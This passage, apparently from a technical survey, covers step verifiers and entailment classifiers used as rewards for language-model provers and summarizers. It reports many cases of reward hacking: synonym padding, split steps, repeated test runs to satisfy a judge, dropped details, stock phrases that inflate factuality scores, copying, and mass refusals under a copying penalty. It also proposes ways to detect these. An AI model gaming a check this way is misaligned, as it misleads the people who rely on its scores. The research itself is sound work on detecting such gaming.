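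Cheng and colleagues found that a prover can evade a simpler detector. In one run, they rewarded the prover for both step scores and correct answers. Long, highly repetitive answers that still counted as correct first appeared at update 361, and training collapsed by update 365. They tried using a program that looked for repeated strings to deny such answers credit for being correct. This didn't help much, because the prover switched to near-synonyms.

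A language model can look for repeated ideas instead. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques and was rewarded more when they matched critiques written by people. When the reward counted only how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A reward that also penalized unmatched points worked for longer, but eventually the model repeated identical critiques. The researchers then told the language model that compared the critiques to check for repeated arguments first.

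Another option is to train a classifier on labels that penalize redundancy. Weir and colleagues trained a small classifier on GPT-4's judgments, which followed a rubric that lowers the score for repeated or irrelevant premises. On the science arguments in RDTE, it had 68% precision and 57% recall. It was more precise than the off-the-shelf NLI classifier but missed more valid arguments. However, it gives a single score for sufficiency, and the researchers did not separately measure how well it detects redundancy. It also judges one step at a time, so a prover could avoid the penalty by moving the repeated material into its own step, where each premise appears only once.

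### Rewarding information and progress

Prasad and colleagues measure how much each step helps a reader predict the final answer, which they call informativeness. A language model estimates the probability of the answer $a$ before and after it sees step $s_i$:

$$\text{gain}_i = \log p(a \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - \log p(a \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

If a step raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the gain is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Repeating that step should leave the probability near 0.5, so the repeat's gain should be about zero. The chain's score is the lowest gain of any step.

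They tested the measure by adding one useless step to proofs from EntailmentBank. The table compares informativeness with the best ROSCOE metric on the same 0-to-1 scale as before. Some of the ROSCOE metrics are designed to detect repetition.

| Added step | Informativeness | Best ROSCOE metric |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrase | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.67 | 0.54 |

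Informativeness was better at finding irrelevant sentences and slightly better at finding paraphrases, while exact copies were easier to find by looking for repetition. But informativeness makes too many mistakes to serve as a strict filter. A rule that required a positive gain from every step would have accepted only 73% of the human-written proofs, along with 35% to 39% of the padded ones. A good step may help only in combination with the next. When the researchers looked at pairs of steps, 88% of the human-written proofs passed, but so did about 70% of the padded ones.

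A prover can also raise its informativeness without reasoning well, because the measure uses the prover's own answer, whether or not it is right. A first step that simply asserts "erosion made the canyon wide" makes that answer easy to predict and so gets a large gain. Informativeness therefore has to be used with a validity score. On school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy was 17.3% without selection. When Prasad and colleagues used their metrics to choose among 20 solutions, accuracy was 19.6% with correctness alone, 18.7% with informativeness alone and 20.5% with both.

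Another approach rewards only changes in an estimate of how well the proof is going. The gains and losses then largely cancel out along the way, so the total depends on where the proof starts and ends. Zhang and colleagues train a model to estimate $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ makes the right answer unreachable, given that the solution was still on track before it. The reward for the step is

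$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t).$$

A harmless step with $h_t = 0.01$ gets a reward of −0.01, and a doubtful one with $h_t = 0.5$ gets −0.69. These rewards sum to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the solution ends in the right answer, which is another form of the product rule. No step can earn a positive reward, so copying an earlier step gains nothing.

In their experiments, the reward stayed in line with accuracy, and the model did not fall into repetition. It scored 77.8% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 71.6% and 72.0% for the two reward models that had led to repetition. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the link between the step rewards and the final outcome. But the change of sign may explain much of it, since that change by itself stops extra steps from raising the total reward. A reward that is never positive also favors short solutions, and it still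 depends on an estimate that a prover might learn to exploit.

When the steps of a proof cite their premises by label, a program can find some of the steps that don't contribute to the target claim. It traces the citations back from the target and ignores every step it does not reach. A prover could get around this by citing its useless conclusions in later steps. The program can detect this by deleting a step, giving its premises directly to the later steps that cited it, and scoring those steps again. If the scores don't drop, the deleted step was unnecessary. If they do, it was probably a small step worth keeping, because it helped the verifier confirm the later ones.

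### Penalties and step limits

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the reward itself. One, called Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step score and caps the result at zero:

$$r = \min(v - \eta,\, 0).$$

With a threshold of 0.9, Clip gives no reward to a step that scores 0.99 and a penalty of 0.50 to a step that scores 0.40. The other change, Delta, rewards the differences between the scores of neighboring steps, which limits the total reward however long the solution is. Both changes made training stable. But under Clip, a prover can still reduce the penalty for a doubtful step by splitting it. If a step that scores 0.40 is split into two that score 0.80 each, the total penalty falls from 0.50 to 0.20.

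*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) applies the same idea to models that carry out tasks by running commands. A language model judged whether these models had followed good working habits, such as fixing a fault and testing again, but they could satisfy the judge by rerunning the same test several times. The researchers added a program that subtracts a point for repeated or empty commands and never awards one, so that models can't gain points by exploiting it.

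The size of a penalty also matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 from a solution that keeps returning to early steps for partial credit without reaching the exact answer. The total can't fall below zero, so a solution that has earned 0.1 loses only 0.1.

Length limits are simple but crude. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that withhold the reward from answers above a target length. A step limit stops endless copying, but it also penalizes long proofs that need every step, and a prover can meet it by packing several inferences into one step. The developer can make that harder by allowing only one sentence per conclusion and two or three premises per step.

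Gao and colleagues also used a test that developers can run before training. They added nonsense steps to correct solutions, or repeated an existing step, and found that the padded versions received higher total rewards than the originals, even with a penalty for length. For a proof verifier, the same test should include paraphrased steps, unneeded premises and weak steps split in two. If any of these changes raises the proof score, the prover can raise its reward without improving its argument.

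## Checking the verifier on scientific and technical text

Most of the tests described so far use photo captions, puzzles or school science. A prover that writes about clinical trials or engineering produces different steps, so a verifier's error rates on everyday sentences may not apply to them. A domain shift is a difference between the text a model was trained on and the text it later judges.

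### How technical steps differ

*SciNLI* (Sadat and Caragea, 2022) contains sentence pairs from research papers on computational linguistics. Its sentences are longer than those in SNLI. On average, the first sentence in a pair has 27 words and the second has 26, compared with 14 and 8 in SNLI. About 30% of the words in the second sentence also occur in the first, compared with 53% in SNLI, so a classifier that relies on shared words will probably reject many sound technical steps.

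The table lists other differences. *NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) describes several of them in clinical trial reports and is the source of the examples of terminology and unstated knowledge.

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Terminology | The drug trastuzumab has six brand names, and the gene ERBB2 has more than 20 aliases. |
| Numbers and units | A premise gives a dose in grams, and the conclusion gives it in milligrams. |
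| Symbols | "n = 29" means that the group had 29 members. |
| Unstated knowledge | A patient who spends most of the day in bed cannot join a trial that requires a WHO score below 2. |
| Hedging | "The drug may reduce relapses" does not entail "The drug reduces relapses". |
| References to earlier steps | "By the bound in step 3, the error is negligible." |

The following step requires a unit conversion. A protocol allows at most 1,200 mg of a drug per day, and a patient took 0.5 g three times a day, so the patient exceeded the limit. The step is valid because three doses of 500 mg make 1,500 mg. Changing one digit, so that each dose is 0.4 g, would make the total exactly 1,200 mg and the step invalid.

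Another step depends on unstated knowledge. A clinical note reads "WBC 12, Hct 41", and the conclusion is that the patient's WBC is slightly elevated. The reader has to know that WBC stands for white blood cell count, that the missing unit is thousands per microliter, and that the normal range ends at about 11. Romanov and Shivade (2018) give this pair as a typical error in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, where the models labeled the conclusion a contradiction.

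### General and in-domain training

Romanov and Shivade's dataset, MedNLI, allows the cleanest comparison because it copies SNLI's design. Four clinicians wrote three conclusions, one per label, for each of 4,683 sentences from patients' medical histories. Three neural networks trained on SNLI scored between 48% and 50% on the clinical test, where guessing would score 33%. The same networks scored between 70% and 74% when trained on clinical pairs instead, although SNLI has about 50 times as many pairs. Training on general pairs first and clinical pairs afterwards added at most 2.4 points.

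These networks are older than BERT, so the size of the gap is out of date. Some of the benefit of clinical training may also come from cues in the wording. Gururangan and colleagues' conclusion-only classifier had an F1 score of 61.9 on MedNLI, between its scores on MNLI and SNLI. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) confirmed that the clinicians' wording can be used to predict labels, much as crowd workers' wording can.

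Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018), in *SciTaiL*, turned school science questions and their candidate answers into conclusions and used sentences from the web as premises, so no conclusion was written to fit a label. Premises and conclusions share many words whether or not the conclusion follows. However, SciTail's premises alone contain a cue to the label. In *End-Task Oriented Textual Entailment via Deep Explorations of Inter-Sentence Interactions* (2018), a classifier given only the premise scored 73.4%, higher than two more complex models given both sentences. *DocNLI* (2021) reports that RoBERTa scored 78.2% on SciTail after training only on a general collection of longer texts. That model could not have learned SciTail's cue from this training, so its score is better evidence of an ability that transfers. Further training on SciTail brought it close to the best results of the time.

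A general classifier can't be scored directly on SciNLI, because SciNLI defines its labels differently. Sadat and Caragea took adjacent sentences from papers and labeled each pair by its linking phrase, which they then deleted. "Therefore" marks reasoning, "in other words" and "in particular" mark entailment, and "however" marks contrast. The "entailment" label covers pairs in which either sentence is more specific, so the second sentence often doesn't follow from the first. The "reasoning" label is closer to a proof step, but it records that an author wrote "therefore", whether or not the inference was sound. A verifier trained on these labels would learn to recognize sentences that sound like conclusions.

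NLI4CT compares models with general and biomedical pretraining. Experts wrote 2,400 statements about breast cancer trials, half true and half false, and the researchers trained several models on 1,700 of them. RoBERTa, which has general pretraining, judged 64.2% of the test statements correctly. BioBERT, which is BERT with additional pretraining on biomedical text, got 63.8%, and ordinary BERT got 55.0%. BioBERT's precision and recall imply that it accepted 38% of the false statements. BERT did better without the trial reports (60.6%) than with them, so it evidently learned little from the reports. Many reports were too long for the models' input, but giving the models only the relevant facts made no significant difference. Language models that reason in stages have since done much better on this test.

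### A shortcut in scientific claims

Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, trained four models on each of two datasets and tested them on both. SciFact contains claims that experts wrote from research abstracts, and HealthVer contains claims based on the public's health questions. The evidence supports each claim, refutes it or leaves it undecided. Each training set had 1,008 examples. The table gives macro-F1.

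| Model | Trained on SciFact, tested on SciFact | Trained on SciFact, tested on HealthVer | Trained on HealthVer, tested on HealthVer | Trained on HealthVer, tested on SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | 87.5 | 31.5 | 62.4 | 53.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 86.4 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.8 | 43.2 | 53.6 | 37.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.4 | 44.4 | 65.2 | 69.3 |

The models trained on SciFact had learned a shortcut. Every undecided claim in SciFact has an empty evidence field, so a model can label these claims perfectly without reading them. HealthVer pairs its undecided claims with relevant but inconclusive evidence, so the shortcut fails there, and BioLinkBERT's F1 for undecided claims fell from 100 on SciFact to 0.3 on HealthVer.

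Three of the four models trained on HealthVer also did worse on SciFact, so the table only partly supports Kumar's argument that domain shift can't explain the collapse because it happened in only one direction. BioLinkBERT's overall accuracy fell from 87% to 40%. By a rough calculation, which assumes the test sets have about the same mix of labels as the full datasets, its accuracy on claims with decisive evidence fell only from about 83% to 69%. Most of the overall drop therefore came from the shortcut, and a smaller part from the change of text.

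For a step verifier, an undecided claim corresponds to an invalid step whose premises are on topic but insufficient. Training on SciFact provides no examples of such claims. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) cites a DeBERTa classifier with an F1 of 88% on SciFact, and Kumar notes that the same classifier scored 48% on HealthVer.

### MiniCheck and text written by language models

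Small entailment classifiers are still used to check what language models write. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) split a response into single claims and check each one with such a classifier. They flag the whole response if the classifier predicts with high confidence that the source contradicts any claim.

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes training data that teaches the fact checker of that name to combine sentences. Half of the 14,000 synthetic examples start from a claim that a person wrote:

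1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences. If a check by GPT-4 confirms that the fact no longer follows, the claim gets the label "unsupported".

In one example, a stadium originally held 1,500 people and renovations doubled its capacity, which supports the claim that it holds 3,000. The version of the text that omits the renovations does not support that claim. The other half of the data comes from real news articles. GPT-4 summarizes part of an article, a program deletes one sentence of that part at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary still follow from the remaining text.

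The same claim can therefore appear with both labels, as in the training data for NLProofS. The checks in step 4 are needed because 53% of the documents meant not to support the claim still did. When three researchers labeled 80 of the finished examples, they agreed with about 79% of the automatic labels. Even so, removing the synthetic data from MiniCheck's training lowered its average score from 74.7 to 59.9.

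That score comes from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten datasets of human-labeled claims, nearly all written by language models. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a model accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50. The table gives scores for three of the checkers, first with a threshold at the midpoint of their score range and then with a threshold chosen separately for each dataset.

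| Checker | Midpoint threshold | Threshold chosen per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on NLI data (11 billion parameters) | 61.0 | 62.9 |
| SummaC-CV, which combines NLI scores for parts of a document | 62.1 | 71.3 |
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 74.7 | 75.1 |

GPT-4 scored 75.3 on the same test. SummaC-CV gained 9 points with no further training, so a badly placed threshold can explain much of an apparent failure on new text. The T5 classifier gained only 2, which means its scores did not separate supported claims from unsupported ones well at any threshold.

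The most technical part of the benchmark contains answers to questions from experts in 32 fields. MiniCheck scored 59.0 there and GPT-4 scored 59.2, and no model scored above 60 with the midpoint threshold. Nobody had trained the writers of these claims to pass MiniCheck, so the scores don't show how reliable it would be as a reward.

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a larger version of MiniCheck on other technical claims. It scored 77.4 on LLM-AggreFact but 50.0 on SciFact, and it correctly judged 51.3% of claims based on school arithmetic problems, where guessing would get 50%. The paper's own 1-billion-parameter model, which writes a short explanation before its verdict, scored 78.1, 64.7 and 52.2 on the same three tests. Adding about 1,000 scientific and arithmetic examples to its training raised these scores to 79.2, 66.4 and 61.0.

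The SciFact figures need caution. A version of the model that gave no explanation scored 21.7, so reversing all its answers would have scored 78.3. A score that far below chance suggests a problem with the labels or the input format. The arithmetic test is more convincing because it pairs every document with one correct claim and one that contains a plausible but wrong number.

### Three effects behind one accuracy figure

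A verifier can score lower on technical text because the words are unfamiliar, the inferences are harder, or the share of valid steps is different.

Unfamiliar vocabulary seems to matter least for modern models, at least between related fields. *MSciNLI* (2024) trained RoBERTa either on 25,000 pairs from one of five areas of computer science or on a mixture of the same size from all five. In each area, the two approaches scored within a point of each other. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that RoBERTa's score drops by about 2 points when it is moved to a different subfield. Medicine is further from everyday text, but word representations learned from clinical notes improved the MedNLI networks by only 1 to 3 points. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) provides a test for fields outside computer science.

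The type of inference has a larger effect. BioBERT's F1 on NLI4CT was 0.59 for statements that involved numbers or comparisons and 0.69 for the rest. Kumar gives an example of a familiar numerical error. A claim stated that male prisoners were ten times as likely to harm themselves as female prisoners, but the evidence had the groups reversed. Mistral-7B matched "ten times" and missed the reversal. REVEAL showed a similar gap between matching evidence and drawing inferences.

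A developer can separate these two effects by having experts rewrite some technical steps in everyday words, keeping the numbers and the logic. The verifier's errors were due to vocabulary if it classifies the rewritten steps correctly, and to the inference if it makes the same errors again.

The share of valid steps can change the verifier's usefulness even if its error rates stay fixed. Suppose it accepts 90% of valid steps and 20% of invalid ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 steps.

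| | 80% of steps valid | 20% of steps valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps accepted | 720 of 800 | 180 of 200 |
| Invalid steps accepted | 40 of 200 | 160 of 800 |
| Precision | 95% | 53% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 82% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |

Nearly half of the accepted steps are invalid in the second case, yet accuracy falls by only 6 points and balanced accuracy doesn't change. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of valid steps, $r$ the share of those that pass and $f$ the false-acceptance rate,

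$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If only 20% of steps are valid and $r$ is still 90%, the false-acceptance rate must fall from 20% to 2.5% for precision to reach 90%. The share of valid items does vary this much between datasets. Between 10% and 77% of claims are unsupported in the LLM-AggreFact test sets, and by the figures in *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), 37% of SciTail pairs are valid.

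### Testing on the prover's own steps

Because all three effects depend on what the prover writes, the developer needs labeled steps from that prover in the new domain:

1. Draw steps at random from the prover's proofs, including attempts to prove false claims. Take one step per proof, since a proof often repeats the same mistake. Keep the definitions and earlier results that the step relies on.
2. Have at least two experts label each step without seeing the verifier's score. Decide beforehand which background knowledge a reader may supply. The clinicians who wrote MedNLI disagreed mostly about "definitely true" and "maybe true", because one would think of an exception, such as a patient who was lying, that the other had not considered.
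3. Sort the steps by type, such as unit conversions, arithmetic, uses of a definition, hedged claims and references to earlier results. Calculate the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates for each type.
4. Use half of the labeled steps to choose a threshold that gives the required precision, and measure the error rates on the other half.
5. Repeat the test whenever the prover changes noticeably, since both its errors and its share of valid steps may have changed.

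The number of steps to label depends on how precisely the developer wants to know the false-acceptance rate. For a margin of error $m$ at 95% confidence, the test needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 f(1-f)}{m^2}$$

invalid steps. If $f$ is around 20%, a margin of 5 points requires 246 invalid steps and a margin of 10 points requires 62. These numbers apply to each type of step separately, and only to the half of the data kept for measurement. If only 20% of the prover's steps are invalid, finding 246 of them means labeling about 1,230. The researchers who checked MiniCheck's data took about 100 seconds per example, so one expert would need about 34 hours at that speed, and probably longer for difficult material.

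To show with 95% confidence that the false-acceptance rate is below 2.5%, the developer must test the verifier on about 120 invalid steps and find that it accepts none of them.

A new threshold can't fix a verifier that scores invalid unit conversions as high as valid ones. A calculator or an expert should check those steps until the verifier has better training data. The threshold also has no effect if the prover's reward is the raw score. In that case the developer has to reward only steps that pass the new threshold, or adjust the scores to match the experts' labels.

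## What happened when summarizers were scored and trained with entailment classifiers

A summary should contain only what its article supports, so an entailment classifier can check a summary much as it checks a reasoning step, with the article as the premise and the summary as the conclusion. Researchers have used these classifiers to measure how many summaries contain errors, to select the best of several candidates, and to reward a summarizer during training. People then checked some of the results, so this work shows how far a rising entailment score can be trusted.

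### Measuring and selecting summaries

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues tested using entailment classifiers to select summaries in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019). Summarizers of the time often joined the wrong parts of a sentence. For example, one article reported that Prince George would soon be an older brother because the duchess was due to give birth, but the summary described Prince George as giving birth. Crowd workers found errors in about a quarter of the summaries from two recent systems, and in 8% of those from a system that kept closer to the article's wording.

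Falke and colleagues had a summarizer write several candidates for each article and kept the one with the highest entailment score. For a summary $S$ with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and an article $D$, the score is

$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j),$$

where $N(d, s_j)$ is the probability that the article sentence $d$ entails $s_j$. The formula takes the maximum because one supporting sentence is enough, and the average because every summary sentence needs support.

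In the first test, each article had five candidate summaries, at least one correct and one incorrect. The summarizer's own first choice was wrong for 42% of the articles. Choosing with BERT trained on MNLI reduced this to 28%. An older classifier, ESIM, reduced it only to 39%, and two other classifiers increased it. When the researchers then used ESIM on 100 new articles with 100 candidates each, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM had replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. But having 100 candidates gives a classifier more opportunities to choose an incorrect summary that it scores too highly, and training a summarizer on the classifier's scores creates far more of these opportunities.

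Some of the errors that the classifiers overrated resemble the HANS examples. In one article, the home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after he died. In one candidate, the home "was built for inspection". All five classifiers gave this candidate an entailment probability of at least 96%, and four scored it above a correct one.

*Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) followed an MNLI classifier through its training and found that its accuracy at ranking summaries varied widely, with no clear relation to its accuracy at entailment. In *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, Barrantes, Herudek and Wang (2020) got better rankings by training classifiers on ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool classifiers.

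In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) instead made training data that resembled summarizers' mistakes. Their program took sentences from news articles and swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or added or removed "not". For correct examples, it kept the original sentences or paraphrased them by translating them into another language and back. FactCC, a BERT classifier trained on a million of these examples, had a balanced accuracy of 74% on real summary sentences, compared with 52% for BERT trained on MNLI.

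The comparison put the MNLI classifier at a disadvantage because the researchers had removed the neutral pairs from its training data. It therefore had no examples of conclusions that the premise neither supported nor contradicted, and unsupported claims of this kind are common in summaries. FactCC did less well when Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) tested it on five other datasets in *SummaC*, where its balanced accuracy was between 58% and 63%.

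Laban and colleagues found that ordinary NLI classifiers did better when they compared single sentences instead of whole texts. In their example, a classifier gave a three-sentence summary an entailment probability of 0.91, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. They then scored every article sentence against every summary sentence, took the highest score for each summary sentence, and averaged those scores. The highest scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Falke and colleagues had used the same formula, but with a better classifier it reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1% across six datasets. Replacing the maximum with a small trained layer raised this to 74.4%.

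Deleting the third sentence raises the example's score from 0.67 to 0.985. The increase is correct as a measurement, because the shorter summary has no unsupported sentence. But if the score is used as a reward, a summarizer can easily raise it by deleting any doubtful sentence.

*TRUE* (2022) compares 12 such metrics on 11 datasets. One of the best was an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on ANLI. The comparison uses the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. The T5 classifier averaged 81.5%. On the larger of two sets of summaries from XSum, a collection of BBC news articles, it scored 77.9%, so an inconsistent summary scored higher than a consistent one about 22% of the time. It also missed subtle errors, such as the claim that "philately" is a French word when the source described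 it as the English version of one.

### The classifier as a reward

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used this T5 classifier to train summarizers. The work was mainly on XSum, which treats the first sentence of each news article as the summary and the rest as the article. The first sentence often contains facts that the rest does not repeat, and earlier researchers had found that only about 20% of these reference summaries were entailed by their articles. A summarizer trained to imitate them therefore learns to add unsupported details.

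The researchers first trained a summarizer on the reference summaries in the usual way. They then had it write new summaries, scored these with the classifier, and adjusted its weights to raise the reward. For an article $x$ and a summary $y$, the total reward is

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,\ln p(\text{entailment} \mid x, y) \;-\; \alpha \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the summarizer now gives to the summary, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gave before this stage. The second term penalizes departures from the starting model and is called a KL penalty because its average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It discourages summaries that the starting model would hardly ever have written, such as a few stray words that happen to score well.

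The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the summarizer with the highest average reward gives each summary a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\; p(\text{entailment} \mid x, y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

If two summaries start out equally likely and the classifier scores them 0.9 and 0.6, setting $\alpha = 0.2$ gives an exponent of 4 and makes the first summary about 5 times as likely as the second. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 raises the exponent to 9 and makes the first summary about 38 times as likely.

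The table shows the results for the largest summarizer, which also had 11 billion parameters. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries per model. "Filtered" is a summarizer trained in the usual way, but only on reference summaries that the classifier accepted. The two reward-trained models also differed in how randomly they sampled words during training.

| Summarizer | Classifier accepts | Raters find supported | Raters find main idea | Length (tokens) |
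|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Filtered | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| Reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

Training with the weaker penalty doubled the share of supported summaries. The summaries also became more concise and more likely to contain the main idea, and the summarizer did not copy long passages. Using the classifier as a reward worked much better than using it to filter the training data.

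The classifier still accepted many summaries that the raters did not. Before training, at most 43% (27.3/63.9) of the summaries it accepted were supported, even if it accepted every supported summary. After training, the limit was 60% (56.6/94.7). These limits are approximate because the classifier's figures cover the whole test set and the raters' cover only 100 summaries. The raters also had instructions to answer "no" for any slight deviation from the article.

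Most of the improvement was nevertheless real. The share of accepted summaries rose by 30.8 points and the share of supported ones by 29.3, so the gap between them grew only slightly, from 36.6 to 38.1 points. With the stronger penalty, acceptance rose by 19.2 points and support by 11.7, so the gap grew more. But samples of 100 are too small to show that the penalty caused this difference.

The classifier accepted at least 50% of unsupported summaries before the summarizer was trained (36.6 of every 72.7) and at least 88% afterward (38.1 of every 43.4). The summarizer had mostly stopped making the errors that the classifier could detect. A developer who measured the false-acceptance rate only on the starting model's summaries could have badly underestimated the rate after training.

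### What the summarizer changed and what it kept

To see how summaries came to be classified as entailed, Roit and colleagues saved the summarizer at regular intervals during training with the stronger penalty. They examined 60 articles for which the classifier's verdict changed between one saved version and the next, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of these cases, the new summary dropped a detail. For example, an earlier summary reported that two people had been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter, and a later one left out the suspicion. In 13 cases, the new summary was more general. For example, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. The new summary made a different claim in 16 cases and replaced a detail in 8. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

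The crowd workers who wrote SNLI used the same two methods, dropping details and making them vaguer, to turn a caption into a conclusion it entailed. Both are often legitimate ways to avoid an error in a summary.

The smallest summarizer, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries too much. During training they shrank to half the length of the references, while the classifier accepted more of them. Using a strong classifier 50 times the size of the summarizer did not prevent this collapse. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger models can better balance the reward against the penalty, and that a larger starting model gives lower probabilities to uninformative summaries, which makes the penalty more effective. They used the same settings for every model size, so different settings might have prevented the collapse.

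The classifier also missed many small additions. Most raters judged 39 of the 100 summaries from the best model to be unsupported. In 28 of these, the problem was a small addition, mostly a name, number, place or role that was not in the article. One article mentioned a man called Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him an ambassador, which he had been. The classifier accepted most of these additions. Roit and colleagues think it may have relied on its own knowledge, much as a step verifier can supply a missing premise from memory.

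### Raising the score without improving the summary

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, directly tested whether edits could raise the scores given by six metrics. These included a version of SummaC, MiniCheck, two other specially trained models (AlignScore and UniEval), and GPT-4o-mini prompted to rate consistency.

They first trained a small network to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called an example easy if the network was confident and correct, and hard if it was confident and wrong. Every metric did worse on the hard examples. This suggests that the metrics use similar features, although wrong labels may explain part of the drop. In *TRUE*, for instance, 35 of 80 manually checked examples that the three best metrics all got wrong were mislabeled.

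The next test used summaries with known errors, each paired with a version that people had minimally corrected. A good metric should score the corrected version higher and be unaffected by harmless rewording. SummaC's score did not rise after the corrections. For most of the metrics, adding a random sentence from the source to an incorrect summary, which left the error in place, raised its score about as much as correcting it did, or more.

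Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for phrases that were common in high-scoring summaries and chose the fragment "the document discusses". On its own, this phrase scored on average more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC, MiniCheck, AlignScore and UniEval. These scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 points when either the phrase or a sentence asserting that the summary was entailed was added to the end of a summary. That increase was often larger than the difference between summaries by large and small language models. In one extreme case, the phrase raised MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49.

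The researchers added these phrases by hand, so the test does not show that a summarizer would learn to use them in training. A KL penalty would discourage odd fragments, but it would do less to stop phrases that already sound natural. In a proof, "as the premises show" or "it follows from the facts above" would sound natural in almost any step. A developer can test such phrases on a verifier in a few minutes by adding them to invalid steps.

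GPT-4o-mini was much less affected by the added phrases and reliably scored corrected summaries higher, but it relied partly on its own knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles and altered versions in which a fact had been replaced with a false one. When the article is altered, the model should score the false summary that the article supports above the true one that it doesn't. GPT-4o-mini ranked the two summaries wrongly in 3.1% of cases with altered articles and 0.2% with accurate ones. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries was also narrower with altered articles.

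An error rate of 3.1% is small, but the test used clear contradictions. The added job title in the O'Malley example is subtler, because nothing in the article conflicts with it.

### Later rewards for longer answers

Researchers have recently used similar rewards for longer answers, which give a model more ways to raise its score. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each against web pages. When the reward was only the share of correct claims, the model wrote shorter and less detailed answers. When they also rewarded detail, the model could raise its score by adding correct but less relevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

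Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms. For an answer with $T$ claims, $F$ of them correct, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}].$$

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards detail. The third rewards answers that a language model rates as better overall than a reference model's answer, and this discourages irrelevant facts. After training with this reward, the share of correct claims was 23.1 percentage points higher on average across six tests, and the answers contained 23% more correct facts.

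In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest example of reward hacking. They trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded them for the share of their sentences that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck classified as supported. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions. An "empty" sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

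| Training | Supported (reward) | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Matches known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward and KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward and copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

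With the reward alone, the model copied short extracts from the passages. Copying earned more reward because the checker marked the model's own sentences as unsupported 3.7 times as often as copied ones. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but the model refused more questions and wrote more empty sentences. With a penalty for copying, it instead refused nearly two-thirds of the questions.

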